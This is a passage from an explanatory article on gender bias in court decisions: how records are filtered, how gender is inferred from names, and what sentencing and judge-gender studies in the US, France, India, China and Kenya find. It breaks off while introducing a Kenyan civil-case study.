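# Gender bias in judicial decisions and court records, and the risks of automating legal analysis

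## What gender bias in court decisions means and how records are made

Gender bias in judicial decisions means that courts treat similar cases differently because of the gender of someone involved. Researchers have looked for it in sentencing, compensation awards, divorce and child custody, and they disagree about how common it is and which sex it harms. Developers now train programs on collections of past rulings, some to predict how a court will decide and others to draft legal text. What these programs learn about men and women depends on what past courts did and how much of it was recorded.

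### Disparity, bias and discrimination

A *disparity* is a difference in outcomes between men and women, whatever its cause. *Bias* is the part of a disparity that arises because courts treat similar cases differently based on gender. *Discrimination*, in the legal sense, is a conclusion a court reaches by applying a test. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the applicant must show that people in relevantly similar situations were treated differently, and the government must then show an objective and reasonable justification for the difference.

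A Portuguese case shows how the three can differ. An operation in 1995 damaged a woman's nerve and left her in pain, incontinent and unable to have sexual relations. A Lisbon court awarded her €80,000 for the suffering. In 2014 the Supreme Administrative Court cut this to €50,000. Its reasons included that she had already been in pain before the surgery and that, at 50 and with two children, she was at an age when sex was "not as important as in younger years". Another Portuguese court had awarded €224,459 and €100,000 to two men in their fifties whose sex lives had suffered from medical errors.

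The gap between those awards is a disparity, but the figures cannot show how much of it is bias, because the injuries and the courts were different. In *Carvalho Pinto de Sousa Morais v. Portugal* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights nevertheless found discrimination, by five votes to two. The majority contrasted the woman's case with the two men's, but it relied mainly on the wording of the Portuguese judgment, from which it concluded that her age and sex appeared to have been decisive. The dissenting judges objected that two judgments, neither available in full, could not establish a pattern, and that the majority had cited no awards to other women. They were right about the statistics, but the majority did not need a pattern to find a stereotype in one court's reasoning. That finding does not show how often other courts reason the same way.

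The claimant's gender was at issue there. In other cases it may be that of the defendant, a parent, the victim of a crime, a lawyer or the judge. Bias can also favour women as well as disadvantage them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on human and automated judicial decisions, lists experiments and studies of court data that report "benevolent sexism", a protective attitude towards women that can bring them lighter treatment. By contrast, UN Women's *No country in the world has reached full legal equality for women* (2026) puts women's legal rights worldwide at 64 per cent of men's. That figure concerns the law itself. Where a statute gives women fewer rights, a judge who applies it faithfully will produce unequal outcomes, and it is for the legislature to change the law.

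### From a dispute to a published judgment

People drop out at every stage between a dispute and a published ruling. First, the law has to recognise the conduct as a wrong. In 54 per cent of countries, the legal definition of rape is not based on lack of consent, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Justice systems failing women globally, says UN Women*. Some survivors therefore have no crime to report.

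For a court record to exist, someone has to go to the police or file a claim, and many couples separate without doing either. *Disentangling Societal Inequality from Model Biases* (Dutta, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), a study of Indian divorce judgments, cites an analysis of the 2011 census in which separations outnumbered divorces by almost three to one. Couples who separate informally leave no divorce file, however badly one of them fared. In criminal matters, the police also filter complaints and may take some complainants less seriously than others.

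Decisions about arrest and charge narrow the group again. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that when an officer considers arresting someone and decides against it, there may be no administrative record of that person. Police also close some cases themselves by issuing a caution, a formal warning that produces no judgment. In England and Wales they issued 43,700 cautions in 2023, 23 per cent of them to women.

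The mix of men and women therefore changes from stage to stage. The Ministry of Justice's *Statistics on Women and the Criminal Justice System 2023* (2025) gives these figures for England and Wales:

| Stage | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Arrests, 2023/24 | 16% |
| Prosecutions, 2023 | 22% |
| Prison population, June 2024 | 4% |

The rise between arrest and prosecution reflects the types of offence involved. Many minor prosecutions involve no arrest, and women's cases are more often minor. Evasion of the television licence fee alone made up 12 per cent of all prosecutions of women. The ministry warns readers not to take such differences as evidence of unequal treatment. Women's share of cases also changes over time. In the United States, their share of arrests rose from 14 per cent in 1980 to 27 per cent in 2024, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Women's Justice by the Numbers*.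 If a program were trained on old American cases, its training data would therefore include relatively few women.

Many cases that reach court end without a reasoned decision. A defendant who pleads guilty has no trial, so no judge weighs the evidence of guilt. At the Crown Court, which hears the more serious cases in England and Wales, 60 per cent of women and 67 per cent of men pleaded guilty in 2023. A collection of only contested trials would therefore contain a somewhat larger share of women than the court's full caseload. Plea bargaining, in which a defendant admits guilt in return for a lighter charge or sentence, ends a large share of American criminal cases but fewer than one in 200 in India. Civil claims and custody disputes can end in private settlements, and the court file seldom shows who gave way or why.

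Even when a judge decides a case, the public record can be thin. India is the largest example. *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023) uses about 77 million case records from 2010 to 2018, taken from eCourts, a government platform that covers more than 7,000 trial courts. These records include the dates of filing, hearing and decision, the names of the parties, the judge's position, the sections of law and the final outcome. Sometimes the outcome is recorded only as "disposed". The researchers could class only 27 per cent of outcomes as clearly good or bad for the defendant.

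Only a small part of the data could be used to answer a specific question. Restricting it to criminal cases, where a good outcome is easier to define, left 23 million records, of which 10 million could be linked to a particular judge. Removing bail decisions, courts with only one judge and cases in which the gender of the judge or defendant was unclear left 5.3 million, about 7 per cent of the original total.

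Publication is the last filter, and its rules vary by country. Dutta and colleagues worked from Indian Kanoon, a free search engine for Indian judgments. Family and district courts usually handle divorce in India, while high courts take some of the disputes that remain unresolved. A collection that leaned towards the high courts would over-represent the most bitter marriages. Published judgments can also affect people outside the original case, because judges in common-law systems rely on earlier cases to decide new ones. *Sexism in the Judiciary* (2021), a study of language in case law, identifies this use of precedent as a way for old biases to reappear in new judgments, which can happen without any software.

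### Inferring gender from names

Court records often leave out gender. In the magistrates' courts of England and Wales, which deal with less serious offences, sex is missing or unknown for about 30 per cent of defendants. Most of these defendants are probably in minor cases that a magistrate can decide without them present. The eCourts records have no field for gender.

Researchers then have to infer gender from names. Ash and colleagues trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on 13.7 million names from the Delhi voter rolls, which label each name by gender. The network processes a name letter by letter in both directions and estimates the probability that it belongs to a woman. The researchers left the gender blank if neither gender had a probability of at least 65 per cent. They classified 96 per cent of judges but only 74 per cent of defendants, largely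 because clerks had often entered just part of a defendant's name.

Dutta and colleagues instead used rules to identify gender. They looked for phrases such as "respondent-wife", "daughter of" and "wife of", titles such as Mrs. and the Indian forms Shri and Smt., and regional naming customs, such as the surname Kaur, which only Punjabi women bear. The phrase "husband of" never occurred in their data. They could assign gender in only 17,306 of 25,635 cases and excluded the remaining third. If the excluded cases differ from the rest, for instance because some courts keep poorer records, the results describe only the better-documented cases.

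Guessing people's gender from their names also produces errors. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* compared the guesses of four common gender tools with what 19,924 social scientists reported about themselves. The most popular tool was wrong 4.6 per cent of the time overall, according to the researchers' summary, *What's in a Name?* But it misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, and Chinese women 43 per cent of the time. Because the tools offer only two answers, they were wrong about every nonbinary person.

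Ash and colleagues' classifier did well by comparison, getting 97 per cent right when a person checked its answers on court records. That check covered only 100 names, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 8 per cent. Even a low error rate matters when the records contain far fewer people of one sex. If a tool errs on 3 per cent of each sex in a group of 800 male and 200 female defendants, it will label 24 men as women and 194 women correctly, so 11 per cent of the people it labels as women will be men. If the errors are unrelated to how the cases ended, they will shrink a true gap of 10 percentage points between the sexes to just under 9, so errors of this kind are more likely to hide a disparity than to create one.

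### Separating bias from other causes

The most common way to look for bias is to compare men and women whose cases are otherwise alike. A *control variable* is a fact about a case, such as the offence or the defendant's criminal history, that a study holds constant. In England and Wales the average prison sentence in 2023 was 12.2 months for women and 21.8 months for men, but women were more often sentenced for offences that carry short terms. Controlling for the offence removes that part of the gap, but not the effect of facts the researcher never sees. For example, if prosecutors read witness statements that are missing from the data, and such statements are more common in cases involving one sex, any difference they cause will look like an effect of gender.

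Adding statistical controls can hide gender bias. Suppose police charge men with assault and women with disorderly conduct for the same shove. A study that compares men and women facing the same charge may find that judges sentence them equally, but it will miss the unequal treatment by police. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) distinguish *direct* discrimination, where a decision-maker responds to group membership itself, from *systemic* discrimination, where a neutral decision passes on unequal treatment from elsewhere. They ask researchers to state what makes two people comparable. Researchers studying courts must often choose between comparing people who did the same thing and comparing people who face the same charge, and this choice can change what they find in the same data.

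*Selection* is the distortion that arises because the cases in a record differ from those that never reached it. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, reanalysed police data and concluded that ignoring selection may severely understate the racial disparity in police violence. Gaebler and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that a researcher can measure discrimination by a prosecutor among people already under arrest, even if the arrests were discriminatory, provided the data include everything relevant that the prosecutor saw. The two positions are compatible because they answer different questions. A study of sentencing can reach sound conclusions about judges without showing how the legal system as a whole treats men and women.

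*Quasi-random assignment* greatly reduces the problem of unseen facts. Courts assign cases to judges in a way unrelated to the merits of the cases, so researchers can trace differences in outcomes to the judges. In India, each combination of police station and charge goes to a fixed courtroom, and judges rotate through the courtrooms every few months, so a defendant can hardly predict who will be sitting. In an earlier version of *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, Ash, Asher and colleagues (2021) describe the ideal experiment as one in which two identical defendants, charged with the same crime at the same station on the same day, go before different judges. They approximate this by comparing people who faced the same charge in the same court and month.

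They use it to look for *in-group bias*, more favourable treatment of parties who share the judge's gender or other group. The calculation is a difference between two differences:

(men's acquittal rate before male judges − men's rate before female judges) − (women's acquittal rate before male judges − women's rate before female judges)

A positive result means that defendants do better before a judge of their own gender. Suppose every judge, male or female, acquits 20 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women in identical cases. The result is then zero, because the judge's gender makes no difference to either group, even though every judge is biased against women. The Indian study's finding of no in-group gender bias therefore does not rule out a bias that all judges share.

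*Judgment prediction* uses a statistical model to forecast a court's decision from the facts of a case. Training adjusts the model until its forecasts match past outcomes as closely as possible, so success means matching what courts did, whether or not they were right. A *language model* is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, as in chatbots and legal assistants. Researchers also use language models to measure bias in court records, but Dutta and colleagues warn that some of the inequality they find may come from the models themselves.

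A program, unlike a judge, can process the same case twice. A *counterfactual test* does this with only the gender changed and compares the answers. Experiments on prosecutors similarly vary the suspect's race in an otherwise identical set of facts. But changing "she" to "he" leaves every other detail in place, including the charge as the police wrote it and any *proxy*, a fact such as parental leave that indirectly reveals gender. In the example of the shove, a program could pass the test by giving the same answer for a man and a woman on each charge, and still recommend a heavier penalty for the man because the police recorded his shove as assault.

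## Gender gaps in criminal charging and sentencing

On average, courts in the United States, France, and England and Wales give women lighter sentences than men. Part of this gap comes from differences in the crimes men and women commit and in their criminal records. Researchers disagree about how large the rest is, and about whether it arises at sentencing or earlier, when prosecutors decide what to charge. Much of the detailed evidence comes from American federal courts, where researchers can link the records of several agencies and follow a case from arrest to sentence.

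### Federal sentences

Women made up 12 per cent of people sentenced in federal court in fiscal year 2025. Their average sentence was 33 months, against 53 months for men, and 81 per cent of them went to prison, against 95 per cent of men, according to *Federally Sentenced Women*, published by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines. Women's cases were milder in several respects. 71 per cent of women were in the lowest of six criminal history categories, against 47 per cent of men, and 9 per cent of women's offences involved weapons, against 13 per cent of men's.

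The US federal sentencing guidelines are a grid. The seriousness of the offence sets the row, the defendant's criminal history sets the column, and the cell where they meet gives a range, such as 27 to 33 months. The ranges were binding until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*. In 2025 the bottom of the range averaged 51 months for women and 65 for men, a 14-month gap before the judge chose a sentence. The average sentence was 18 months below the bottom of the range for women and 12 months below it for men. Some of these reductions went to defendants who helped the prosecution in another case.

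The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023) has also estimated the gap with other differences between cases held constant. In fiscal years 2017 to 2021, women's sentences were 29.2 per cent shorter than men's when all sentences were included, but only 11.3 per cent shorter when only prison terms were. The estimates differ mainly because women were 39.6 per cent more likely to receive probation, a sentence served outside prison. For example, if judges sent 95 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women to prison for 40 months each and gave the others probation, counted as zero months, the average sentence would be 38 months for men and 32 for women. This is a gap of 16 per cent, even though the men and women sent to prison received equal terms.

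The lower figure probably also understates how differently judges treat men and women when setting prison terms. If judges imprison men in borderline cases but give women probation, more of the male prisoners will have milder cases, which lowers the average male term and brings it closer to the female average. This selection effect arises when judges decide whether to imprison someone, just before the step the study measures.

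### From arrest to sentence

Most studies of sentencing compare men and women with the same conviction or the same position on the guideline grid. An invented example shows how much this comparison can miss. Police arrest 100 men and 100 women for the same conduct. Prosecutors bring a heavy charge against 80 of the men and 50 of the women, and a light charge against the rest. Judges give everyone on the heavy charge 60 months and everyone on the light charge 20 months.

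- Men's average: (80 × 60 + 20 × 20) ÷ 100 = 52 months
- Women's average: (50 × 60 + 50 × 20) ÷ 100 = 40 months

A study will find no gender gap in sentences if it compares people on the same charge, but will find that men's sentences are 30 per cent longer if it compares everyone arrested for the same conduct. That 30 per cent gap is evidence of bias only if the arrest record omits no important facts, such as the presence of a weapon.

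In *Estimating Gender Disparities in Federal Criminal Cases*, Starr (2012) made the second kind of comparison with real cases. She linked records from the marshals, prosecutors, courts and Sentencing Commission to follow cases from arrest to sentence. Her main sample included about 232,000 people sentenced between fiscal years 2001 and 2009 for drug, property, fraud, regulatory and violent crimes. She left out immigration cases, where deportation is often the main concern, and categories in which over 95 per cent of defendants were men, such as weapons offences.

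Men in this sample received an average of 64 months in prison and women 25, counting non-prison sentences as zero. To compare similar cases, Starr first estimated the probability *p* that a defendant was male, given the arrest offence, criminal history, race, age, education, citizenship and whether the case had several defendants. She then gave each man a weight of 1/*p* and each woman a weight of 1/(1 − *p*). For example, if 80 men and 20 women share the same offence and background, *p* is 0.8. Each man then has a weight of 1.25 and each woman a weight of 5, so each group's total weight is 100. Once the groups are balanced this way for every kind of case, recorded differences between men's and women's cases can't explain a gap between the weighted averages.

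The estimated average sentence was about 60 months if courts treated everyone as they treated men, and about 37 months if they treated everyone as they treated women. This 23-month difference makes men's sentences 63 per cent longer than women's, or women's 39 per cent shorter than men's. The 39 per cent figure is the one comparable to the commission's 29.2 per cent.

Earlier federal studies had found gaps of about 10 to 30 per cent. Starr showed how much of the difference between those estimates and hers came from the choice of control variable. When she replaced the arrest offence with the final offence level on the guideline grid, using the same defendants, the extra time that women would serve if courts treated them as men fell from 61 per cent of their average sentence to 22.5 per cent. Controlling for the final offence level leaves out any gender gap that arises when prosecutors, defence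 lawyers and judges help to decide that level.

She also tested how much counting only prison terms distorts the gap. That method gave a gap of about 34 per cent. She then removed as many men as would have avoided prison if courts had treated them like women. Nobody can tell which men these were, so she tried several assumptions, and the most extreme raised the gap to about 67 per cent. Selection before sentencing was a smaller problem. Prosecutors brought 92.2 per cent of men and 90.7 per cent of comparable women before a district judge, and the conviction rates were 93.2 and 91.4 per cent respectively.

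Starr next estimated how much each stage of a case contributed to the gap. She started with the gap that remained after controlling for the arrest offence and the defendant's background, then added the outcome of each stage in turn as a further control and measured how much the gap shrank.

| Stage | Share of gap, non-drug cases | Share of gap, drug cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial charge | 9% | 33% for charge and bargaining together |
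| Bargaining over the charge | 4% | (included above) |
| Fact-finding for sentencing | 60% | 30% |
| Judge's final decision | 27% | 37% |

Most of the gap was therefore in place before the judge's final decision. In non-drug cases, the charge contributed little to it and fact-finding contributed far more. During fact-finding, the court settles details that move a defendant up or down the guideline grid, such as the amount of money lost, the quantity of drugs or the defendant's role in a group. Judges formally make these findings, but they usually accept what the two sides have agreed in a plea deal. In a 1996 survey, 92 per cent of judges said their findings infrequently or never departed from the plea agreement.

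The table shows when outcomes for men and women diverge, but not whether the divergence was fair. Courts find facts to identify differences between cases that an arrest code misses. If men arrested for fraud had stolen more on average than women, accurate findings of loss would lengthen the men's sentences, and the table would include that difference in the gap. Starr found that loss amounts could account for up to 20 per cent of the non-drug gap, but the data did not show how closely the courts' findings matched the real losses.

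The gender gap was almost the same before and after *Booker*, at 61.5 and 60.1 per cent, although judges had more freedom afterwards. Starr did not treat this as a test of the ruling's effect, since other things changed over the same years. But her results give a reason to doubt that stricter guidelines would close the gap. Rules that bind judges more tightly to the charge and the agreed facts give more power to prosecutors, who shape both.

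The figure of 63 per cent comes from the 2012 working paper. The abstract of the journal version, Starr (2015), *Estimating Gender Disparities in Federal Criminal Cases*, still reports large unexplained gaps that arise mostly before the final sentencing decision, but gives no percentage. In 2012 Starr wrote that previous studies had reported much smaller gaps because they ignored the earlier stages. In 2015 she described her approach more mildly, as a complement to those studies.

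### Evidence from Kansas and France

Federal courts handle a small and unusual share of American crime. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Butcher, Park and Piehl (2017) examined all of the roughly 119,000 state felony convictions in Kansas from 1998 to 2011. Men and women were convicted of quite different crimes. Forgery made up 28 per cent of women's non-drug convictions but only 7 per cent of men's.

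In non-drug cases, women were 19.8 percentage points less likely than men to go to prison. Controlling for the severity of the offence reduced the gap to 15 points, and adding criminal history reduced it to 5.5. Adding age, race, the type of lawyer, the plea and other case facts reduced it only to 5.4. Differences between the cases thus explained a little over 70 per cent of the gap in imprisonment and about 95 per cent of the gap in the length of prison terms. In drug cases, the controls reduced the gap in imprisonment from 14 points to 5.8, but 71 per cent of the gap in prison length remained.

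The Kansas finding that about 30 per cent of the gap is unexplained and Starr's figure of 63 per cent measure different things. Butcher and colleagues report the share of the original gap that remains after controls, while Starr reports the remaining gap as a percentage of women's average sentence. In Starr's data, the original gap was 39 months, and 15 months, or 39 per cent of it, remained after she weighted the men to resemble the women. In Kansas, about 12 per cent of women in non-drug cases went to prison, so an extra 5.4 points would raise their rate by about 45 per cent. The two studies' results are much closer on either measure than a comparison of 30 and 63 per cent would imply.

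Butcher and colleagues controlled for the severity of the offence of conviction, which is settled after charging and bargaining, so their method would count any effect of lenient charging as part of the explained gender gap. They acknowledge that gender discrimination may have influenced some of the case facts they held constant.

French courts did not use plea bargaining in the early 2000s, so sentencing there can be studied without it. In *Gender disparities in criminal justice*, Philippe (2017) studied French convictions from 2000 to 2003 for offences carrying up to ten years in prison. Men received an average of 47 days in prison and women 19. Philippe then controlled for the exact offence, using about 1,400 legal categories, as well as the court, the date, the type of procedure and the defendant's age, nationality and criminal record. Women's sentences were still 15 days shorter, a gap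 equal to a third of the average sentence in the whole sample. The published version, *Gender Disparities in Sentencing* (Philippe, 2020), gives the same estimate.

Crimes in the same category can differ in severity, even with 1,400 categories, so Philippe found 2,382 pairs of a man and a woman whom the same court convicted on the same day of committing the same crime together. In about 70 per cent of the pairs, both people received the same prison term, usually none. The man received the longer term in 22 per cent of pairs and the woman in 4 per cent. The woman's term was 38 days shorter on average in the working paper. The University of Bristol's *Gender Stereotypes See Female Criminals Fare Better in Court*, a later summary of the research, reports a difference of 25.6 days, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

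Men may have received longer prison terms because they more often led the offence. The court records do not identify leaders, so Philippe looked at pairs in which the woman appeared to have the worse case. In 136 pairs, the woman had been convicted on more charges, but the man received the longer term in 25 per cent of them and the woman in 10 per cent. In another 255 pairs, the woman had the longer criminal record, and the two fared about equally. She received the longer term in 16.5 per cent of these pairs and he did in 14.1 per cent. Among same-sex pairs, the partner with the longer record received more time in 29.9 per cent of cases and less in 7.5 per cent. A longer record therefore seems to have removed the advantage women otherwise had, without leaving them worse off than men.

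This is strong evidence that the French gap did not come only from men committing worse crimes. The two people in each pair shared a main charge, a court and a hearing date. They could still differ in facts that the records omitted, including jobs and children. Crimes committed by couples may also not be representative of crime in general.

### Explanations for the remaining gap

An article for the Federal Bar Association (2014) describes three theories of why courts might treat women more leniently. Under *paternalism*, judges want to protect women from punishments, such as long prison terms, that they consider women unfit to endure. Under *social control*, a woman's ties to family and other support groups already regulate her behaviour, so the court has less need to imprison her. The *multifactor* theory adds practical concerns, above all the care of children.

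The childcare explanation has the clearest support. Starr found that treating women like men would lengthen their sentences by 52 per cent among people without children, 59 per cent among married parents and 67 per cent among single parents. She also cites an experiment in which judges were less likely to recommend prison for imaginary defendants who cared for children, but not for those who supported children financially. Childcare can explain only part of the total gap, since the gap was still above 50 per cent among defendants without children.

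Federal law gives judges little formal room to consider defendants' children. The guidelines permit a reduction for extraordinary family hardship, which 2.4 per cent of women and 0.8 per cent of men received. This reduction explains at most 2 per cent of the gender gap. Prosecutors and judges therefore seem to take children into account informally, and mainly for mothers. In Starr's data, single men with children received longer sentences than comparable single men without children. Courts may treat mothers and fathers with the same duties differently, but this pattern does not prove it, because mothers are more likely than fathers to have sole custody, which the records did not show.

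The records offer less support for the social control theory. Controlling for marital status and the number of dependants left the gap unchanged at about 60 per cent. But these are crude measures of a person's ties, and a judge may learn far more about someone's family from a lawyer's speech or a probation report.

Women may also play smaller parts in group crimes. Some lawyers told Starr that officials tend to see a woman arrested with her boyfriend as his follower, whether or not she was. The gap was 66 per cent in cases with several defendants and 51 per cent in cases with only one. Formal findings about each person's role could explain about 14 per cent of the gap in non-drug cases and 20 per cent in drug cases, but the records do not show whether those findings were accurate. A shorter sentence is correct if the woman did have a minor role, but biased if the court only assumed so because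 she was a woman. The French pairs with more charges against the woman suggest that a smaller role is not the full explanation.

Differences in conduct that the data miss are harder to rule out. A man and a woman arrested for assault may have used very different amounts of force. Starr added details from the arresting officers' notes, including guns, drugs and child victims, and the gap hardly changed. For drug arrests before 2004, she could also control for the quantity seized, which reduced the gap only from 58 to 54 per cent. Among people arrested with similar quantities, courts later attributed larger amounts to men than to women. This is the study's best evidence that negotiated facts differ from the original evidence in ways that favour women, though an investigation can turn up more drugs after an arrest.

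Cooperation with prosecutors explains only a small part of the gender gap. Women received reductions for helping in another case slightly more often than men (20 per cent against 17 per cent). These reductions could account for up to 9 per cent of the gap in drug cases and almost none of it in other cases. The effects of illness, addiction and past abuse are harder to measure. They explained no more than 2 per cent of the gap when judges cited them as a formal reason for leniency, but most of their influence may go unrecorded.

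When people describe judges as chivalrous, they usually mean paternalistic, and few studies test for paternalism directly. Butcher and colleagues tested for it by ranking Kansas judges twice, by how often they imprisoned men and by how often they imprisoned women. If only some judges were protective of women, a judge who was among the harshest towards men might be among the most lenient towards women. The researchers found no clear evidence of such changes in rank, although the judges differed widely in severity. Like the Indian comparison of male and female judges, this test cannot detect a bias that all judges share, because the ranking would then be the same for both sexes.

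Judges and prosecutors might also assume that a man is more dangerous because men reoffend more often on average. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Starr had no data on reoffending and could not test this explanation. Under American constitutional law, however, statistical accuracy alone does not make a generalisation about the sexes a permissible reason for unequal treatment, an issue that also arises with risk scores.

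Other researchers expect courts to be harsher on some women. Under the theory of *double deviance*, courts punish a woman who commits a crime both for breaking the law and for violating social expectations of women. The criminologist Carly Lightowlers found such a pattern for intoxication in a study of assault sentencing. According to the University of Liverpool's *If intoxicated, courts treat women twice as harshly as men*, intoxication raised the probability of custody by 13.4 per cent for women and 5.7 per cent for men.

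Those numbers do not fully support the headline. They compare how much drunkenness adds to women's and men's risk of custody, and a drunk woman may still be less likely to go to prison than a drunk man if her risk was lower to begin with. The same court can be lenient towards women in general and withdraw part of that leniency when a woman's behaviour seems unfeminine. Federal firearms cases do not fit even this weaker claim well. Judges sent 69 per cent of women and 95 per cent of men to prison for these offences in 2025, a much wider gap than for drug trafficking (91 and 98 per cent). These figures do not control for differences between cases, though, and the women's firearms offences may have been less serious.

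No single theory accounts for the federal gap, and the percentages for the separate explanations cannot simply be added together, because the same case may involve a child, a minor role and a cooperative defendant. People disagree about what the gap means. Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge, objects to treating women's shorter sentences as the problem, and in *Women and Sentencing* (2020) describes the Sentencing Commission as having reported them "apparently with alarm". Starr asks instead why courts are so harsh on men, many of whom also have children, mental illness or addictions. If those are good reasons for a shorter sentence, courts could give them the same weight for both sexes.

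### Differences by race

The gap is wider among Black defendants. Starr estimated that treating women like men would lengthen Black women's sentences by 74 per cent and other women's by 51 per cent. The difference is mostly because Black men received longer sentences than comparable White men, while she found no significant racial difference among women. Part of the apparent leniency towards women may therefore be particularly harsh treatment of Black men, but that cannot explain the whole gap, which was also large among other defendants.

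More recent figures from the U.S. Sentencing Commission do show racial differences among women. In fiscal years 2017 to 2021, Hispanic women received sentences 27.8 per cent longer than White women did. The difference between Black and White men was smaller, at 13.4 per cent. Hispanic women were also 29.7 per cent less likely than White women to receive probation, and Black women were 11.2 per cent less likely.

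Among women who went to prison, however, Hispanic women's terms were 5.9 per cent shorter than White women's. Selection could produce this result, as it can between men and women, if judges imprison Hispanic women in borderline cases but give White women probation. A researcher who looked only at prison terms would conclude that courts favoured Hispanic women, even though they were more likely to be imprisoned.

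Starr's study could not have shown this pattern clearly. Her main racial comparison was between Black defendants and everyone else, which groups many Hispanic women with White women. She also excluded immigration offences, for which 88 per cent of the women sentenced in 2025 were Hispanic, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission.

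## How the judge's own gender and views affect outcomes

The sentencing studies describe courts as a whole, but judges in the same court may differ in how they treat men and women. Researchers disagree about whether judges favour people of their own gender. A study of Indian criminal courts found no such bias, while others found a small one in Chinese divorce cases and a larger one in Kenyan civil cases. In American federal courts, the gap between men's and women's sentences is somewhat wider under judges appointed by Republican presidents.

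Epstein and Knight argue in *How Social Identity and Social Diversity Affect Judging* that a century of research undermines judges' common claim that they can set their personal leanings aside.

### What a comparison of judges can show

Quasi-random assignment gives male and female judges comparable cases, but lawyers and parties may still behave differently depending on who is on the bench.

The usual measure of in-group bias is the difference between two differences described earlier. It adds men's gain from having a male judge to women's gain from having a female judge. The total is easy to misread, as an invented example shows:

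| | Men win | Women win |
|---|---|---|
| Male judges | 50% | 50% |
| Female judges | 40% | 45% |

If men gain 10 points from having a male judge and women lose 5 points from having a female judge, the two effects add up to 5 points. This would count as in-group bias in a study, even though women do better before male judges.

The total also does not show which judges are biased. If the men's and women's cases were equally strong, the female judges in the example would be favouring women. If the women's cases were stronger, the female judges might be right and the male judges might be undervaluing women's claims. A bias that all judges share does not change the total.

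Gender may also be a proxy for another characteristic. In an example from Ash and colleagues, female defendants more often have children, and female judges are more lenient towards parents. The calculation would show in-group bias even if those judges treated fathers as leniently as mothers.

### Criminal cases in India

Before comparing acquittals, Ash and colleagues checked their assumption about how cases were assigned to judges. They found that female defendants were no more likely than male defendants to get a female judge.

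Female judges acquitted about 17.6 per cent of defendants. Male judges' acquittal rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for female defendants and 0.6 points lower for male defendants. The difference between these gaps, which is the estimated own-gender effect, was 0.1 points (all figures are rounded). The estimate, based on about 5.2 million cases, rules out an effect above 0.6 points at the 95 per cent confidence level. Earlier studies with similar designs, most of them about race, ethnicity or religion, had often reported effects of 5 to 20 points.

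The researchers also found no own-gender effect in cases where gender might matter more, such as crimes against women (mostly sexual assaults and kidnappings) and cases where the victim and the defendant were of different genders. Male judges were about 2 percentage points more likely than female judges to finish a case within six months, but the gap was the same for male and female defendants.

Two features of the data could have hidden an effect. The study classified cases by the judge who first received them, but a different judge made the final decision in about half of the cases. It also counted unclear outcomes as non-acquittals. The estimate stayed close to zero when the researchers kept only cases that the first judge decided, and again when they dropped the unclear outcomes.

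Despite the null result, Indian judges do favour their own group in some cases. When a defendant and a judge shared an uncommon surname, which often indicates a shared caste, the chance of acquittal rose by about 3.3 percentage points, or roughly 15 per cent. Few defendants are in this position, so the effect on the system as a whole is small, but it shows that judges have room for favouritism and that the method can detect it. The version that Ash and colleagues published in 2025 also reports no effect for gender and a limited one for rare names.

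The finding covers only acquittals, so judges could still sentence men and women differently after conviction, and police could take women's complaints less seriously. According to the 2021 draft by Ash and colleagues, women's conviction rate in the raw records was about 1 percentage point lower than men's. This could reflect leniency that all judges share or weaker cases against women, and comparing judges with one another cannot separate the two explanations.

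Women make up 28 per cent of India's district judges. On the study's estimates, appointing more of them would increase acquittals very slightly, by about the same amount for male and female defendants.

### Divorce petitions in China

A judge's gender might matter more in divorce cases, where a man and a woman usually oppose each other and the law gives the judge much discretion. Chinese courts grant a contested divorce if "the emotional relationship is truly ruptured". The law lists some grounds for finding a rupture, such as domestic violence, gambling and long separation, but the judge decides whether the evidence is enough.

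*Do Judges Exhibit Gender Bias?* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 540,525 published divorce judgments from 2014 to 2016. In early 2014 China's Supreme People's Court told lower courts to assign cases at random, and most provinces do this by computer. The researchers identified the judges' gender from court websites, news reports and trial videos, and inferred it from names only for the few judges who remained.

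Judges granted divorces at these rates, before any adjustment:

| | Husband files | Wife files |
|---|---|---|
| Male judge | 27.2% | 28.1% |
| Female judge | 23.2% | 25.8% |

The wife's advantage in the grant rate was 0.9 percentage points before male judges and 2.6 points before female judges, a difference of 1.7 points. When the researchers compared cases in the same court and month, the difference was 1.8 points. It fell to 1.2 points when they compared decisions by the same judge and allowed for female judges responding differently from male judges to facts such as violence, affairs and disputes over children. That is about 4.5 per cent of the average grant rate of 26.5 per cent.

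Cai and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to female judges being harsher towards husbands, since male judges granted husbands' and wives' petitions at similar rates. They are treating male judges as the neutral standard. But wives' petitions more often cited domestic violence, drug addiction and imprisonment, which are strong grounds for divorce. If wives had better cases on average, equal rates would mean that male judges were undervaluing those cases. The study is good evidence that male and female judges respond differently to husbands and wives, but weaker evidence about which group of judges is biased.

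The table also shows that a wife seeking a divorce had a better chance before a male judge, because female judges granted fewer divorces to everyone. Appointing more female judges would therefore not necessarily help wives get divorces, even though the study reports in-group bias among female judges.

The researchers tested several other explanations. The effect was about the same in cases that depended on the wife's own account of the marriage as in cases with clear legal grounds. It should have been larger in the first group if female judges simply understood women's arguments better. The effect also did not vary with the judge's experience, as it might have if wives performed better in front of female judges, since inexperienced judges might be easier to sway. This second test is indirect because the judgments do not record how people behaved in court.

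The data exclude cases settled by mediation, which resolved about 46 per cent of marriage and family cases between 2012 and 2014. The main analysis also leaves out cases heard by a panel. The results therefore describe couples who could not agree and whose case went to a single judge.

### Civil cases in Kenya

Researchers can use civil cases between two people to test whether judges favour defendants and plaintiffs equally. Chen, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of judicial bias*, studied 29,363 such cases from Kenya's higher courts between 1976 and 2020. They excluded cases in which a company, an organisation or the state was a party. Where the court's database did not state who had won, a program inferred the winner from the judgment's text, with about 93 per cent accuracy in a test.

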